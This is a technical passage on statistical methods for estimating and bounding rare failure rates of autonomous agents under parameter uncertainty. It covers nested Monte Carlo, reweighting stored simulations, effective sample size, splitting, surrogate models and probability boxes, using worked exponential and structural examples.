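The simplest check is to double N and see whether the quantiles change, but when failures are rare, they can stay the same even though N is too small. In the exponential example, going from 10,000 to 20,000 plain episodes per draw leaves the 95th percentile at zero, because 96% of draws still produce no failures. The analyst should also look at how many failures each draw produced, and distrust any quantile that depends on draws with only one or two.

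The same comparison can correct part of the error. Gordy and Juneja use the jackknife, which in its simplest form splits each inner sample in half. Doubling the exceedance probability from the full samples and subtracting the average of the probabilities from the two halves cancels the part of the bias proportional to 1/N.

Common random numbers help to separate the effect of θ from luck in the inner loop. The analyst uses the same random draws at every θ, for example by generating standard exponential values once and multiplying them by each θ. In the exponential example, the estimated rate can then never fall as θ rises, although it could with independent draws. The estimates still contain errors, but they now tend to be too high or too low together. Repeating the calculation with new shared numbers shows how large this common error is. With 10,000 plain episodes, there is about a 1% chance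 that the shared set contains a value above 13.8, which would produce a failure at roughly half or more of the sampled θ values.

The analyst can also subtract the noise. Sun, Apley and Staum (2011), in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, show that an estimator modelled on the analysis of variance is unbiased under mild conditions. For failure rates, it amounts to

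Var[P(θ)] ≈ (sample variance of the P̂_i) − (average squared standard error of the P̂_i).

With 10,000 plain episodes per draw, the expected values are 260 and 240, in squared failures per million, which leaves the correct variance of about 20. In a single run with 1,000 outer draws, the difference would often be far from 20, because it depends almost entirely on draws with two or more failures, and on average there is only one such draw. About a third of runs have none, and their estimated variance is negative. The subtraction works well only when the noise is already small compared with the spread. It also leaves the quantiles uncorrected.

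None of these checks detects a type of failure that the importance sampler never produces. Missing these failures lowers every estimate, even though the quantiles can look stable.

### Whether the spread is uncertainty about the rate

Jyrkama and Pandey (2015) argue in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* that analysts often misread the bounds from a nested simulation. In their example, a crack starts in a nuclear plant pipe after a random time, then grows at a random rate through the 40 mm wall until the pipe leaks. The start time and growth rate both have fully specified distributions, so the probability of a leak by any given date is a single number, and the only uncertainty about it within the model is simulation error.

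An analyst can still label one of the quantities epistemic and put it in the outer loop. The average time to a leak is 437 months, and the probability of a leak within that time is about 51%. If the crack's starting time is in the outer loop, each draw almost determines whether the pipe has leaked by then, so the 5% and 95% bounds on the probability are practically 0 and 100%. If the growth rate is in the outer loop instead, the bounds are about 50% and 52%, because growth takes only about eight months. The average is the same in both cases. Jyrkama and Pandey call these "sensitivity bounds". They show how strongly the leak probability depends on each quantity, but they are not a margin of error for the 51%. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* links the problem to software that lets users assign any variable to either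 loop.

In the exponential example, if the analyst put the severity X in the outer loop, each conditional failure rate would be either 0 or 1, and a 90% interval would run from 0 to 0.

Jyrkama and Pandey accept the two-loop method for what they call second-order problems, where the parameters of the distributions are themselves uncertain. In their example, the shape parameter of the starting-time distribution has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean severity θ is also uncertain because it is estimated from a log, so their objection does not apply to it. They consider it an advantage that the bounds then include simulation error from both loops. In a report on an agent, this is a drawback because readers cannot tell how much of the width would disappear with more computing. Using too few outer draws makes the bounds unstable but does not reliably widen them.

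Those who separate the two kinds of uncertainty reply that a failure rate is a proportion and does not include a lack of knowledge. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability as the share of systems that will meet a requirement over the long run. An unknown constant does not vary across those systems, so averaging over it gives a degree of belief instead of a share. Hickey and Langley (2022), in *Alternative metrics for design decisions*, cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that both descriptions of uncertainty should be kept. Chabridon values the separation because it shows decision-makers which uncertainty they could soon reduce. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty Analysis When Separation of Uncertainties Is Required* begins by identifying the uncertain parameters of the stochastic models, as Jyrkama and Pandey would.

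Both sides can therefore agree about θ. They are more likely to disagree about an uncertain input that is not a parameter of any distribution, such as tyre friction. If its distribution is known, Jyrkama and Pandey would treat friction as an ordinary random variable and calculate a single failure probability. That is correct if friction changes from episode to episode with the road surface. But if friction is a fixed, unmeasured property of the one car under test, that car has a definite but unknown failure rate, and the nested spread measures uncertainty about it. Whether a variable's value would change in the next episode therefore matters more than the variable's order.

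The same test applies to sites. The two kinds of site in the earlier example had failure rates of 0.03 and 10 per million. If a fleet splits its driving equally between them, its rate is 5 per million, and putting the site in the outer loop would produce a wide range for a number that is already known. That range is real uncertainty about the failure rate of a single car that will stay at one site, when we don't know which kind it is.

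## Reusing one set of simulations for every parameter value

Nested Monte Carlo runs new episodes for every draw of θ. But θ does not change which disturbance sequences end in failure, so an analyst can save the failing sequences and use them to estimate the failure rate at a new θ without running the simulator again. This works very well for short episodes but can fail badly for long ones, and the estimates may show little sign of the problem.

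### The reweighting estimator

The analyst draws N disturbance sequences from a single density q, called the proposal, and simulates each one once. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral for the failure rate gives

P(θ) = ∫ 1{x ∈ F} [p(x | θ)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

This is an average over sequences drawn from q, so the estimate is

P̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ p(x_j | θ)/q(x_j), summed over the failing episodes.

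This is ordinary importance sampling, with the estimate treated as a function of θ. Safe episodes contribute zero to the estimate at every θ, so the analyst needs to store only N and, for each failing episode, its disturbances and the value of q.

In the exponential example, with the earlier proposal of mean b, 1,850 episodes produce about 680 failures. A failure with severity X contributes (b/θ) exp(X/b − X/θ) to the sum. Estimating the failure rate for a thousand posterior draws of θ takes 680,000 evaluations of this expression and no new episodes. Each draw now takes so little computation that the analyst can use 100,000 of them. About 2,300 episodes are then enough to estimate the 95th percentile of the failure rate to within 8%, compared with 200,000 episodes using two loops.

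Huang and colleagues used this estimator for the bootstrap intervals described earlier and avoided almost ten million trials per log. They note that for an exponential disturbance the same proposal suits every value of the mean, as it did in the nested simulation of the exponential example.

The analyst can also use the stored failures to estimate the failure rate under a different family of distributions. Reweighting them with the density of the earlier generalised Pareto alternative estimates its rate of 92 failures per million with an error of about 6%. This requires storing the disturbances themselves, not just a summary that is sufficient for the exponential family.

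### Errors that all the estimates share

Every P̂(θ) is computed from the same failures, so a lucky or unlucky batch shifts all the estimates together. Huang and colleagues mention this correlation but don't determine its effect. We can calculate it for the exponential example, where the estimates at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the failure rate have a correlation of 0.985. With 1,850 episodes, each estimate is off by about 10%, but their ratio is off by only 2.4%. The analyst therefore learns the width of the distribution on a log scale much more accurately than its position.

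Error from reusing one set of simulations shifts the whole distribution of estimated failure rates up or down, whereas the independent inner-loop noise in nested Monte Carlo widens it. The histogram looks smooth however far it has shifted. *Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method* (Feng and Song, 2020) shows that reuse adds a term proportional to 1/N to the variance of the final result, and that this term remains however many values of θ the analyst uses.

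The analyst can measure the shared error by resampling the N episodes with replacement, including the safe ones, and recomputing the percentiles each time. This again needs no new simulations.

### Choosing the proposal

Reusing plain Monte Carlo runs from the fitted distribution is the simplest choice, but a poor one. If the true mean is 1.2m, the agent fails 10 times per million, and 10 million fresh runs would estimate that rate to within 10%. Reweighting runs from the fitted distribution takes about 104 million runs for the same precision, because failures occur in them at the old rate of one per million. If the true mean is 2m or more, the reweighted estimate has infinite variance. With 20 logged events, the posterior probability of a mean that high is about 0.3%.

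Zhang and Shields choose the proposal density that minimizes the expected squared difference from the plausible densities. They find that it is the average of those densities, weighted by posterior probability. This mixture is the predictive density p̃ from the section on averaging, extended to several families of distributions. It covers every plausible θ, so no draw of θ gets extreme weights merely because its distribution is wider than the fitted one.

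That is a good proposal for the ship's plate in their study, which failed in 9% of cases. For rare failures it covers the parameters but not the failures. With 20 events, only 27 in a million episodes from the predictive density fail. The analyst needs a proposal that favours failure at many values of θ, and can build one by tuning a separate proposal q_k to each of several values θ_k across the posterior and mixing them:

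q(x) = Σ a_k q_k(x), where the shares a_k sum to 1.

The q that minimizes the average relative variance over the posterior is zero outside F and, inside F, proportional to the root mean square of p(x | θ)/P(θ) over the draws of θ. Dividing by P(θ) keeps the runs from all going to the values of θ with the highest failure rates. Because P(θ) is unknown, in practice the formula guides where to place the components after a pilot run.

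As with the predictive density, each episode must use one component throughout, and the analyst multiplies each component's densities over the time steps before averaging over the components.

A mixture can also limit the variance caused by a bad proposal. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their samples from a density aimed at failures and the rest from the assumed operating distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so the variance is never higher than that of plain Monte Carlo with a share 1 − α of the runs. This limit applies only to the operating distribution included in the mixture. With exponential densities, including the one at the largest plausible mean also bounds the weights at every smaller mean. Including only the one at the fitted mean would leave the weights at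 1.2m unbounded.

This limit gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate that holds for any finite number of runs, N. In an adaptive cruise control problem, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the usual binomial bound. The bound requires many runs when failures are very rare. With 95% confidence and equal shares, it contains a term of about 17/N, so certifying a rate of one failure per million takes at least 17 million runs, however good the proposal is. Plain Monte Carlo could certify the same rate with 3 million runs if none of them failed.

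### Likelihood ratios over many steps

For a sequential agent, the likelihood ratio of an episode is the product of the ratios at each step. Small discrepancies therefore multiply, and Delecki and colleagues say the variance grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem.

Take Gaussian sensor noise, simulated with its fitted mean, and reweight it to a mean that is d standard deviations higher. If z is the standardised noise at one step, the ratio there is exp(dz − d²/2). It averages 1, and its average square is exp(d²). Over T independent steps the averages multiply, so the second moment of the weight is

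E[w²] = exp(T d²).

The variance formula in *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) reduces to the same expression when the simulated output is set to 1. When the second moment is M, N weighted runs estimate a quantity that is only weakly related to the weights about as precisely as N/M unweighted runs would.

The plausible size of d depends on how many noise readings the log contains. The mean of n independent readings has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so a shift of one standard error has d² = 1/n and a second moment of exp(T/n).

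| Steps per episode | Logged readings | Second moment, mean off by one standard error | Mean off by two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The second moment therefore depends on the episode length T relative to the log length n, both counted in independent values. Averaged over the whole posterior, it is 1/√(1 − 2T/n), which becomes infinite once an episode is half as long as the log.

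An error in the standard deviation has the same effect. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives a second moment of (1 − ε²)^(−T/2) when the true variance is 1 + ε times the simulated one. Setting ε to √(2/n), about one standard error for a variance fitted to n readings, again gives a second moment close to exp(T/n). If the errors are independent, each additional parameter that is off by one standard error multiplies the second moment by about the same factor.

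Huang and colleagues also saw weights become very large when the parameters were very uncertain. They did not think this made their method less useful, because such large weights also indicate that the fitted model is unreliable. That is reasonable for their single-stage disturbances, but in a long episode the weights can become very large even if the mean of the noise is known to within a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, as in the last row of the table.

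### The weights of the failing episodes

These second moments are averages over all episodes, but only the failing ones enter the estimate. The difference can be enormous.

Suppose an agent drifts, and fails if the sum of 1,000 Gaussian disturbances exceeds 4.75 standard deviations of that sum. At the fitted mean, this happens once in a million episodes. The proposal adds a small constant push at every step so that half the episodes fail. The second moment of the weights over all episodes is about 6 billion, but 540 episodes are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 10%. This is because the likelihood ratio for a shift in the mean depends only on the sum, and the failing episodes that contribute most to the estimate have sums just above the threshold, so their weights are similar. If the mean was fitted to a log of 100 readings, raising it by one standard error increases the failure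 rate to 5.6%, and the same proposal needs only about 200 episodes for the same accuracy. Reweighting therefore works well at both means, but the log leaves the agent's failure rate almost completely unknown.

Now suppose the agent fails only if the disturbance at the last step is extreme, and the proposal changes only that step. The other 999 steps have no effect on the outcome, but their ratios still multiply the weight. With the mean one standard error higher and the same short log, the product of those ratios has a second moment of about 22,000. Half of the failures get less than 0.7% of the average weight, and a very few get nearly all of the total. Most batches contain none of those few, so the estimate is usually too low. This happens at the extreme parameter values, which determine the upper end of the reported range.

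The analyst can avoid some of this noise by stopping the product of ratios at the step where an episode fails. The ratios of later steps average 1 whatever happened before, so leaving them out keeps the estimate unbiased and removes their variance. Stopping there also allows episodes of different lengths, which Feng and Song exclude by assuming a fixed number of random inputs.

### Effective sample size

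The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) describes it as a ratio between the variances of a weighted estimate and an ideal one from unweighted samples. That ratio is hard to compute, so analysts mostly use an approximation by Kong from 1992. *MCMC Importance Sampling via Moreau-Yosida Envelopes* (2025) writes this approximation as the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares, which gives the effective sample size as a fraction of the actual sample size. The approximation ignores the simulated outcome, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that people have sometimes misused it.

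For rare failures, the effective sample size is misleading in both directions. If θ is the value used for plain simulation, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is N, even if no episode failed. With the exponential proposal, it makes the estimate look far worse than it is. Feng and Song apply Kong's approximation to an estimator that divides by the average weight. For 1,850 episodes, the approximation predicts an error of 62 times the failure rate, but the actual error is 12%. They recommend it as a rule of thumb, following Liu (1996), who warned that it can be far off unless the output is fairly flat. A failure indicator that is zero in all but one in a million episodes is not flat in the region that determines the estimate.

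The more useful version includes only the failing episodes:

n_F(θ) = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j², with w_j = p(x_j | θ)/q(x_j).

The relative simulation error at θ is then about 1/√n_F. In the exponential example, the 680 failures have an effective number n_F of 95 at the fitted mean, 82 at the 5th percentile of the failure rate and 112 at the 95th. The analyst should compute n_F for every draw of θ and distrust any percentile that depends on draws where n_F is below about 100, or below the number needed for the required accuracy.

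Because n_F comes from the same sample as the estimate, it is misleadingly high when the batch is missing the failures with the largest weights. It also cannot fall below 1. A second check averages the weights of all N episodes, including the safe ones. This average should be close to 1 at each θ, and a value far below 1 shows that the batch has missed important sequences. A proposal aimed at failures can fail this check without harming the estimate, as with the drifting agent, because it undersamples safe sequences by design. The check is therefore most informative for batches that include some ordinary episodes.

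### When the weights are too uneven

Reducing the number of uncertain parameters is the remedy that takes the least work. The analyst can use the ranking from the quick check to find the parameters that contribute little to the variance of ln P, and fix those at their fitted values. With 1,000 steps and 1,000 logged readings, the second moment is about 150 when five parameters are each off by one standard error, and 2.7 when there is only one such parameter. Fixing a parameter leaves out its small share of the uncertainty, which the analyst has already estimated in the quick check.

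Another remedy is to simulate from several proposals and pool the failures. Feng and Song choose where to simulate before running anything. For each pair of parameter values, they calculate the second moment of the weights, which has a closed form for exponential families, a large class that includes the normal, exponential and gamma distributions. A linear programme then finds the smallest total number of runs that gives every θ an effective sample size of at least N. Many values of θ get no runs of their own. The best pooled estimate weights each batch by its effective sample size for the given θ, and its own effective sample size is the sum of those of the batches. In their experiments, N was set equal to the number of parameter values, and the total number of runs grew almost in proportion to that number, whereas simulating each value separately would have made it grow with the square.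 For rare failures, the plan should use the weights among failing episodes, which requires a pilot run.

Reusing simulations helps less as the number of parameters grows. In the earlier example, the agent fails at its last step, each episode has 1,000 steps, and there are 100 logged readings. Keeping the second moment from the irrelevant steps below 2.7 limits each proposal to means within about a third of a standard error of its own. Seven proposals then cover two standard errors on either side of the fitted mean, which takes far less computation than a thousand separate simulations. But a grid with seven values for each of five parameters has 16,807 points, and with that many the analyst would do better to return to the two loops.

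Often the weights are poor only at the edges of the posterior. The analyst can then run new episodes at the extreme parameter values and add them to the pool. The analyst can also add episodes when a longer log changes the posterior. Zhang and Shields note that their mixture is then no longer optimal and may make the estimates unstable. In parallel work, they keep as many of the old samples as possible and add a few from a correcting density.

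### Proposals with hundreds of dimensions

Reuse requires a proposal whose density the analyst can evaluate, since q(x) appears in every weight. The Gaussian proposals of Delecki and colleagues, which depend on the current state, meet this condition. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) sample the whole sequence at once from a mixture of Gaussians. A full covariance matrix for 202 disturbances contains 20,503 separate numbers, too many to estimate well from 10,000 samples. They therefore let each Gaussian vary freely along only eight directions and give it equal noise in all the others. They reason that an agent usually has far fewer ways of failing than it has disturbances.

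Their largest test simulates an F-16 fighter in a dive, with an automatic system that levels the wings and pulls up while the roll and pitch sensors drift. In all five test configurations, the low-rank mixtures gave a smaller error in the failure probability than mixtures with full covariance matrices.

Such a proposal finds failures efficiently under one set of assumptions, including parameter values that someone chose. In the F-16 problem, about 200 of the 202 random numbers are drift steps with an assumed standard deviation of 0.01. By the formula for a wrong variance, reweighting ordinary episodes to a standard deviation 10% higher gives weights with a second moment of about 90. Whether the stored failures remain useful after this reweighting depends on how similar their weights are, which has to be checked with n_F. If the failures come from steady drift in one direction, as with the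 agent that fails when a sum is large, their weights may vary much less than a second moment of 90 suggests.

### What splitting has to store

Multilevel splitting, the family of methods that includes subset simulation, has no proposal density, but its results can be reused too. A run at parameter value θ₀ produces an estimate of P(θ₀) and a population of failing sequences distributed as failures are at θ₀. For any other θ,

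P(θ) = P(θ₀) · E[p(x | θ)/p(x | θ₀) | x ∈ F].

The analyst averages the likelihood ratio over the final population and multiplies this average by the estimated rate. In the exponential example, reweighting failures from the fitted mean to 1.2m multiplies the rate by exactly 10 in expectation, and the effective number of failures is 96% of the actual number. The method stops working at 2m, where the variance becomes infinite, as it did for plain runs.

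This requires the program to save the complete disturbance sequence of every final failure. Many implementations of splitting copy a promising trajectory partway through and simulate only the continuation. If the program stores only the state at the branching point, it loses the earlier disturbances and cannot compute the likelihood ratio. The program should also record which failures share an ancestor. A thousand failures descended from three early trajectories have only three independent beginnings, so n_F, which is calculated as if the failures were independent, would overstate the information in them. Any relative error in the estimate of P(θ₀) carries over to the estimate at every θ.

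Kruse and colleagues add that the Markov chains used in splitting may need many iterations to find all the ways a system can fail. Running the method at a few well-separated values of θ₀ makes the kinds of failure that are rare at the fitted value more likely to appear.

### Learning the failure set

Instead of storing failures, the analyst can learn the boundary of the failure set. A surrogate ĝ(x) is a fast model, trained on simulated episodes, that predicts whether a disturbance x causes a failure. Since F does not depend on θ, one surrogate serves every parameter value:

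P̂(θ) = ∫ ĝ(x) p(x | θ) dx.

The integral can use millions of points because it never calls the simulator.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The glide slope angle and the distance to the runway describe each simulated approach, and a failure is a missed detection. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the failure probability at each point and the uncertainty of that prediction. Each round adds one test point where the surrogate is most uncertain, one to refine the predicted failure boundary, and one from the predicted failure region. For a deterministic system, the final step weights the surrogate's prediction at each point on a 500-by-500 grid by the probability of that point in operation.

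The method takes that operating distribution as given. Moss and colleagues assume that the glide slope is normal with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and say that historical flight data could supply more accurate distributions. They account for uncertainty about the failure set but not about the parameters. Extending the method to uncertain parameters requires only repeating the final sum with new weights for each draw of θ. This could change the estimated failure rate substantially, because raising the standard deviation to 0.6 degrees would make slopes steeper than 5 degrees more than 13 times as common.

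The operating distribution also determines where the surrogate gets its training data, which complicates reusing the simulations. All three rules for choosing test points favour conditions that are probable in operation. Under the first two, this preference fades over the rounds, so test points eventually cover the whole boundary, but a limited budget may run out first. The estimate for a parameter value that makes steep slopes more probable then relies on the part of the surrogate with the fewest data. Choosing test points with the predictive density instead of the fitted one would spread them over all the conditions that matter for some plausible θ.

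### How surrogate error enters the rate

The error of the estimate at θ is the probability, under θ, of the safe disturbances that the surrogate classifies as failures, minus the probability of the failures that it classifies as safe. Using more points to compute the integral does not reduce this error. In the exponential example, a surrogate that places the threshold 1% too low overestimates the failure rate by 15% at the fitted mean. With 100 logged events, the overestimate is 17% at the 5th percentile and 12% at the 95th. As with reused episodes, the errors at different θ are mostly in the same direction.

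Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this error. If one episode in a million fails, a surrogate that never predicts a failure is right in the other 999,999, but it estimates a failure rate of zero at every θ. Similarly, a surrogate that misses an isolated failure region because no test point has reached it underestimates the failure rate by that region's probability. The analyst needs to know how accurate the surrogate is near the most probable parts of the boundary, which change with θ.

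Surrogates also mainly suit problems where a few numbers describe the whole episode, as in the runway example. A grid with 500 values per axis is practical in two dimensions but not in ten, and the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of test points. For an agent that meets new noise at each of a thousand steps, the analyst would first have to find a short description of the noise sequence that still determines whether the agent fails.

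Dietrich and colleagues also fit a Gaussian process surrogate to simulated failures, but they avoid the bias by using the region it identifies only to decide where to sample. They then run the real simulator to determine which samples fail, and use likelihood ratios to correct for the sampling. An inaccurate surrogate makes this estimate noisier without shifting its average, because some samples are drawn from the operating distribution and can still reach failures outside the learned region. The same runs can be reweighted for other values of θ, subject to the checks on the weights.

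## Bounding the failure rate with intervals and probability boxes

When an analyst can justify only a range for each parameter, not a distribution over it, they can still calculate lower and upper bounds on the failure rate. This requires searching the ranges for the parameter values that give the lowest and highest failure rates, because sampling would usually miss them.

### Two kinds of probability box

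The cumulative distribution function F(x) of a disturbance is the probability that the disturbance is at most x. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves with the true function somewhere between them:

F_low(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_high(x) for every x.

Faes, Daub and colleagues distinguish two kinds of p-box in *Engineering analysis with probability boxes*. A parametric p-box has a known distribution family and an interval for each parameter, such as the exponential family with a mean between 0.9m and 1.1m. A distribution-free p-box is defined only by its two bounding curves and includes every distribution that fits between them, even some that make no physical sense. A single number, an interval and a fully known distribution are all special cases of a distribution-free p-box.

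Keeping only the outer curves of a parametric p-box turns it into a distribution-free one, which loses information. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017) gives the example of a normal distribution with a mean between −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.0. The lower curve follows the distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.7 up to 0.5, then the one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0. The lower curve as a whole is therefore not a normal distribution, but the distribution-free p-box still includes it.

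This loss has no effect in the exponential example. The agent fails when X exceeds b, which has probability 1 − F(b), so only the heights of the two curves at b matter. The loss has a large effect if the agent fails only at severities between 2m and 2.1m, perhaps because two of its braking modes conflict there. If the mean is within 10% of m, the parametric p-box gives a failure rate between 1.1% and 1.4%. The distribution-free p-box gives a range from 0 to 6.5%, because a distribution between the curves can put as much as 6.5% of its probability in that band, or none.

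### Building a box from data or experts

A parametric p-box requires only a distribution family and intervals for its parameters. These intervals are often estimated from a log. In the exponential example, a range of ±10% is roughly the 95% confidence interval from 400 events. Faes and colleagues note that a p-box built from credible intervals leaves out the tails of the posterior, so its upper bound is not a true worst case.

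An analyst can build a distribution-free p-box from a few summary facts. *Probability Bound Analysis* methods start from a minimum and a maximum, and *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) explains that adding a mean, a standard deviation or some quantiles tightens the bounding curves. These facts constrain the middle of a distribution much better than its tail. The table shows the bounds they imply for the exponential example if the analyst does not assume that the distribution is exponential.

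| What the analyst knows about the severity | Lower bound (per million) | Upper bound (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| It is never negative and its mean is m | 0 | 72,000 |
| Its mean and standard deviation are both m | 0 | 6,100 |
| A log of 100 events, with a 95% band around its curve | 0 | 130,000 |
| It is exponential, with a mean within 10% of m | 0.22 | 3.5 |

The second row uses a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, and the third uses Kolmogorov-Smirnov limits. These limits shift the cumulative curve of the logged values up and down by about 1.36/√n, so they always allow that much probability beyond the largest logged value. With these limits, an upper bound of one in a million would require nearly two trillion logged events. The last row gives narrow bounds on a rare failure rate only because the analyst has assumed a family of distributions.

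*Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2016) describes two ways to combine expert opinions into a probability box. If each expert gives an interval for the disturbance, the analyst weights the intervals by the experts' credibility. The cumulative distribution of the lower ends forms the upper curve of the box, and that of the upper ends forms the lower curve. This method treats disagreement between experts as real variation in the disturbance, so it does not suit a constant such as the mean severity. If each expert instead gives a complete cumulative curve, the analyst takes the highest and lowest values at every point. This second method does not account for the experts' credibility, and the box is valid only if the true curve lies between the experts' curves.

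### Searching the parameter range

For a parametric p-box with parameter range Θ, the bounds are

P_min = min P(θ) and P_max = max P(θ), over all θ in Θ.

In the exponential example, P(θ) rises with the mean, so its bounds are at the ends of the mean's range. With the unrounded multiplier 13.8155, the upper bound is exp(−13.8155/1.1), or 3.5 per million, and the lower bound is exp(−13.8155/0.9), or 0.22 per million. A 10% uncertainty in the mean therefore makes the bounds differ by a factor of 16.

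For a real agent, an optimiser proposes values of θ, and each one needs a rare-event simulation or a reweighting of stored failures. The simplest search evaluates only the corners of the range, where every parameter is at one of its limits. This is correct if P is monotonic in each parameter, for instance when a worse disturbance never turns a failure into a success and raising the parameter always makes worse disturbances more probable. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) relies on a similar property to bound a posterior from only the corner cases of its prior settings.

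When P is not monotone, a corner search can give badly wrong bounds. Suppose a sensor's error is normal with standard deviation 1 and an unknown bias between −1 and 1, and the agent fails if the error exceeds 5 in either direction. Both corners give 32 failures per million, so the lower and upper bounds are the same, but the rate is only 0.57 per million when the bias is zero. The upper bound can also be wrong. If an agent fails only at severities between m and 1.1m, and the mean severity lies between m/2 and 2m, the corners give 2.5% and 3.0%, but a mean close to m gives 3.5%.

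The average score of the failures, from the quick check, is the slope of ln P, so it helps to detect an extreme inside the range. In both examples, the slope has opposite signs at the two ends of the range, so an extreme must lie between them. There can also be one when the signs are equal, so the analyst should try some interior points too.

Simulation error also biases the upper bound, because the optimiser tends to select values of θ where the estimate happened to be high. If 100 values of θ have nearly the same rate and each estimate has a 10% error, the highest estimate is on average 25% too high. With plain Monte Carlo, the lowest estimate is often zero. The analyst should therefore simulate again at the selected θ, with fresh random numbers, and report the new estimate. Reusing one set of episodes for every θ makes the estimates vary smoothly, which helps the optimiser but does not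 remove the error they share.

Choosing θ at random within the range has the opposite problem, because it rarely gets close to a corner. A uniform draw has a one in 10,000 chance of falling in the worst tenth of every parameter's range when there are four parameters, and a one in 10 billion chance when there are ten.

### Sampling probability levels

A distribution-free p-box has no parameters to search. Schöbi and Sudret instead sample probability levels and search over the disturbances:

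1. For each disturbance, draw a level c uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Read across both curves at height c to get an interval of disturbance values, from F_high⁻¹(c) to F_low⁻¹(c).
3. Search all combinations of values within these intervals for the best and worst outcomes.
4. Repeat many times. The share of repetitions in which the worst outcome is a failure estimates the upper bound, and the share in which even the best outcome is a failure estimates the lower bound.

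In the exponential example, level c gives severities from −0.9m ln(1 − c) to −1.1m ln(1 − c). The upper end of this range exceeds b in 3.5 draws per million and the lower end in 0.22 draws per million, the same bounds as before.

An older version, the slicing algorithm, divides each disturbance's levels into a fixed number of slices and tries every combination. Schöbi and Sudret point out that its bounds are conservative (too wide, if anything), whereas random levels can give bounds that are too narrow unless the sample is large. But 20 slices for each of ten disturbances give about 10 trillion combinations, and each needs two searches. Equal slices are also unsuitable for rare failures. In the exponential example, the top slice of 20 has a probability of 5% and extends to infinite severity, so the upper bound on the failure rate can't be below 5%.

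### Four descriptions of one structure

Li and colleagues applied both kinds of p-box and two other methods to the same small problem. A structure fails if its load exceeds its resistance, and both are normally distributed. The resistance has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. For the p-boxes, the resistance has a mean between 45 and 55 and a standard deviation between 9 and 11, and the load has a mean between 18 and 22 and a standard deviation between 3 and 5. The hierarchical model gives each of these four parameters a lognormal prior whose standard deviation is 20% of its mean.

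| Method | Failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Parameters fixed (plug-in) | 2.7 |
| Parametric p-box | 0.05 to 28 |
| Distribution-free p-box | 0.04 to 30 |
| Hierarchical model, prior only | mean 22, 90% interval 0.0004 to 110 |
| Hierarchical model, after five measurements | 90% interval 6.8 to 201 |

The parametric bounds are the lowest and highest values found among a million random parameter draws. The random search came close to, but did not reach, the exact values at the corners, which are 0.048 and 28.5. Dropping the assumption of a normal distribution widened the range very little, because the distribution-free curves came from the same normal distributions and their tails still had a normal shape.

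The hierarchical mean is eight times the plug-in value, but it isn't comparable with the p-box results because the prior is much wider than the intervals. The prior's central 95% interval for the mean resistance is 33 to 72, compared with 45 to 55 in the p-box. Less than 5% of the prior probability lies inside all four intervals. The difference between the hierarchical and p-box results therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about the parameters, not from the methods.

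Li and colleagues then assumed five measurements of resistance and load. The coefficient of variation of the failure probability, its standard deviation divided by its mean, fell from 2.17 to 0.81, which they describe as a 63% reduction in relative uncertainty. The ratio between the ends of the 90% interval also fell, from about 270,000 to 30. However, the interval's absolute width grew from 110 to 194 failures in 1,000, because the measurements showed the structure to be weaker and more heavily loaded than originally assumed.

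Most of the updated interval lies above the p-box's upper bound of 28 in 1,000. The five loads average 31, but the p-box allows a mean load of at most 22. Even with the largest permitted standard deviation, the observed average is four standard errors above that limit. Li and colleagues note that interval and fuzzy models have no built-in way to use new data. An analyst who relies on a p-box therefore has to check separately whether new data contradict the permitted range.

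The second example, the soil under a 10-metre-wide foundation, shows the same pattern. The plug-in failure rate is 39 in 1,000, and the parametric p-box gives a range of 2.8 to 224 in 1,000. After five soil measurements, the 90% interval is 130 to 503 in 1,000. The measured soil weighs 14.7 kilonewtons per cubic metre on average, far below the range of 19 to 21 assumed for its mean.

### Widening the range gradually

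Li and colleagues add a fuzzy-probability step between the p-box and the hierarchical model. Each parameter value gets a membership between 0 and 1, which is 1 at the best guess and falls linearly to 0 at the ends of the range. For each membership level α, the analyst calculates the p-box bounds over the range of parameters with membership of at least α. The resulting bounds are nested and widen as α decreases. In the exponential example, both bounds are 1 per million at α = 1, and they widen to 0.48 and 1.9 per million at α = 0.5 and to 0.22 and 3.5 per million at α = 0.

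The nested bounds show whether better knowledge of the parameters would help. More data are worth collecting if the bounds narrow quickly as α rises, but not if only the upper bound matters for the decision and it hardly moves. The calculation does not show which parameter to study. The analyst should not read α as a probability, since it depends on an arbitrary choice of shape.

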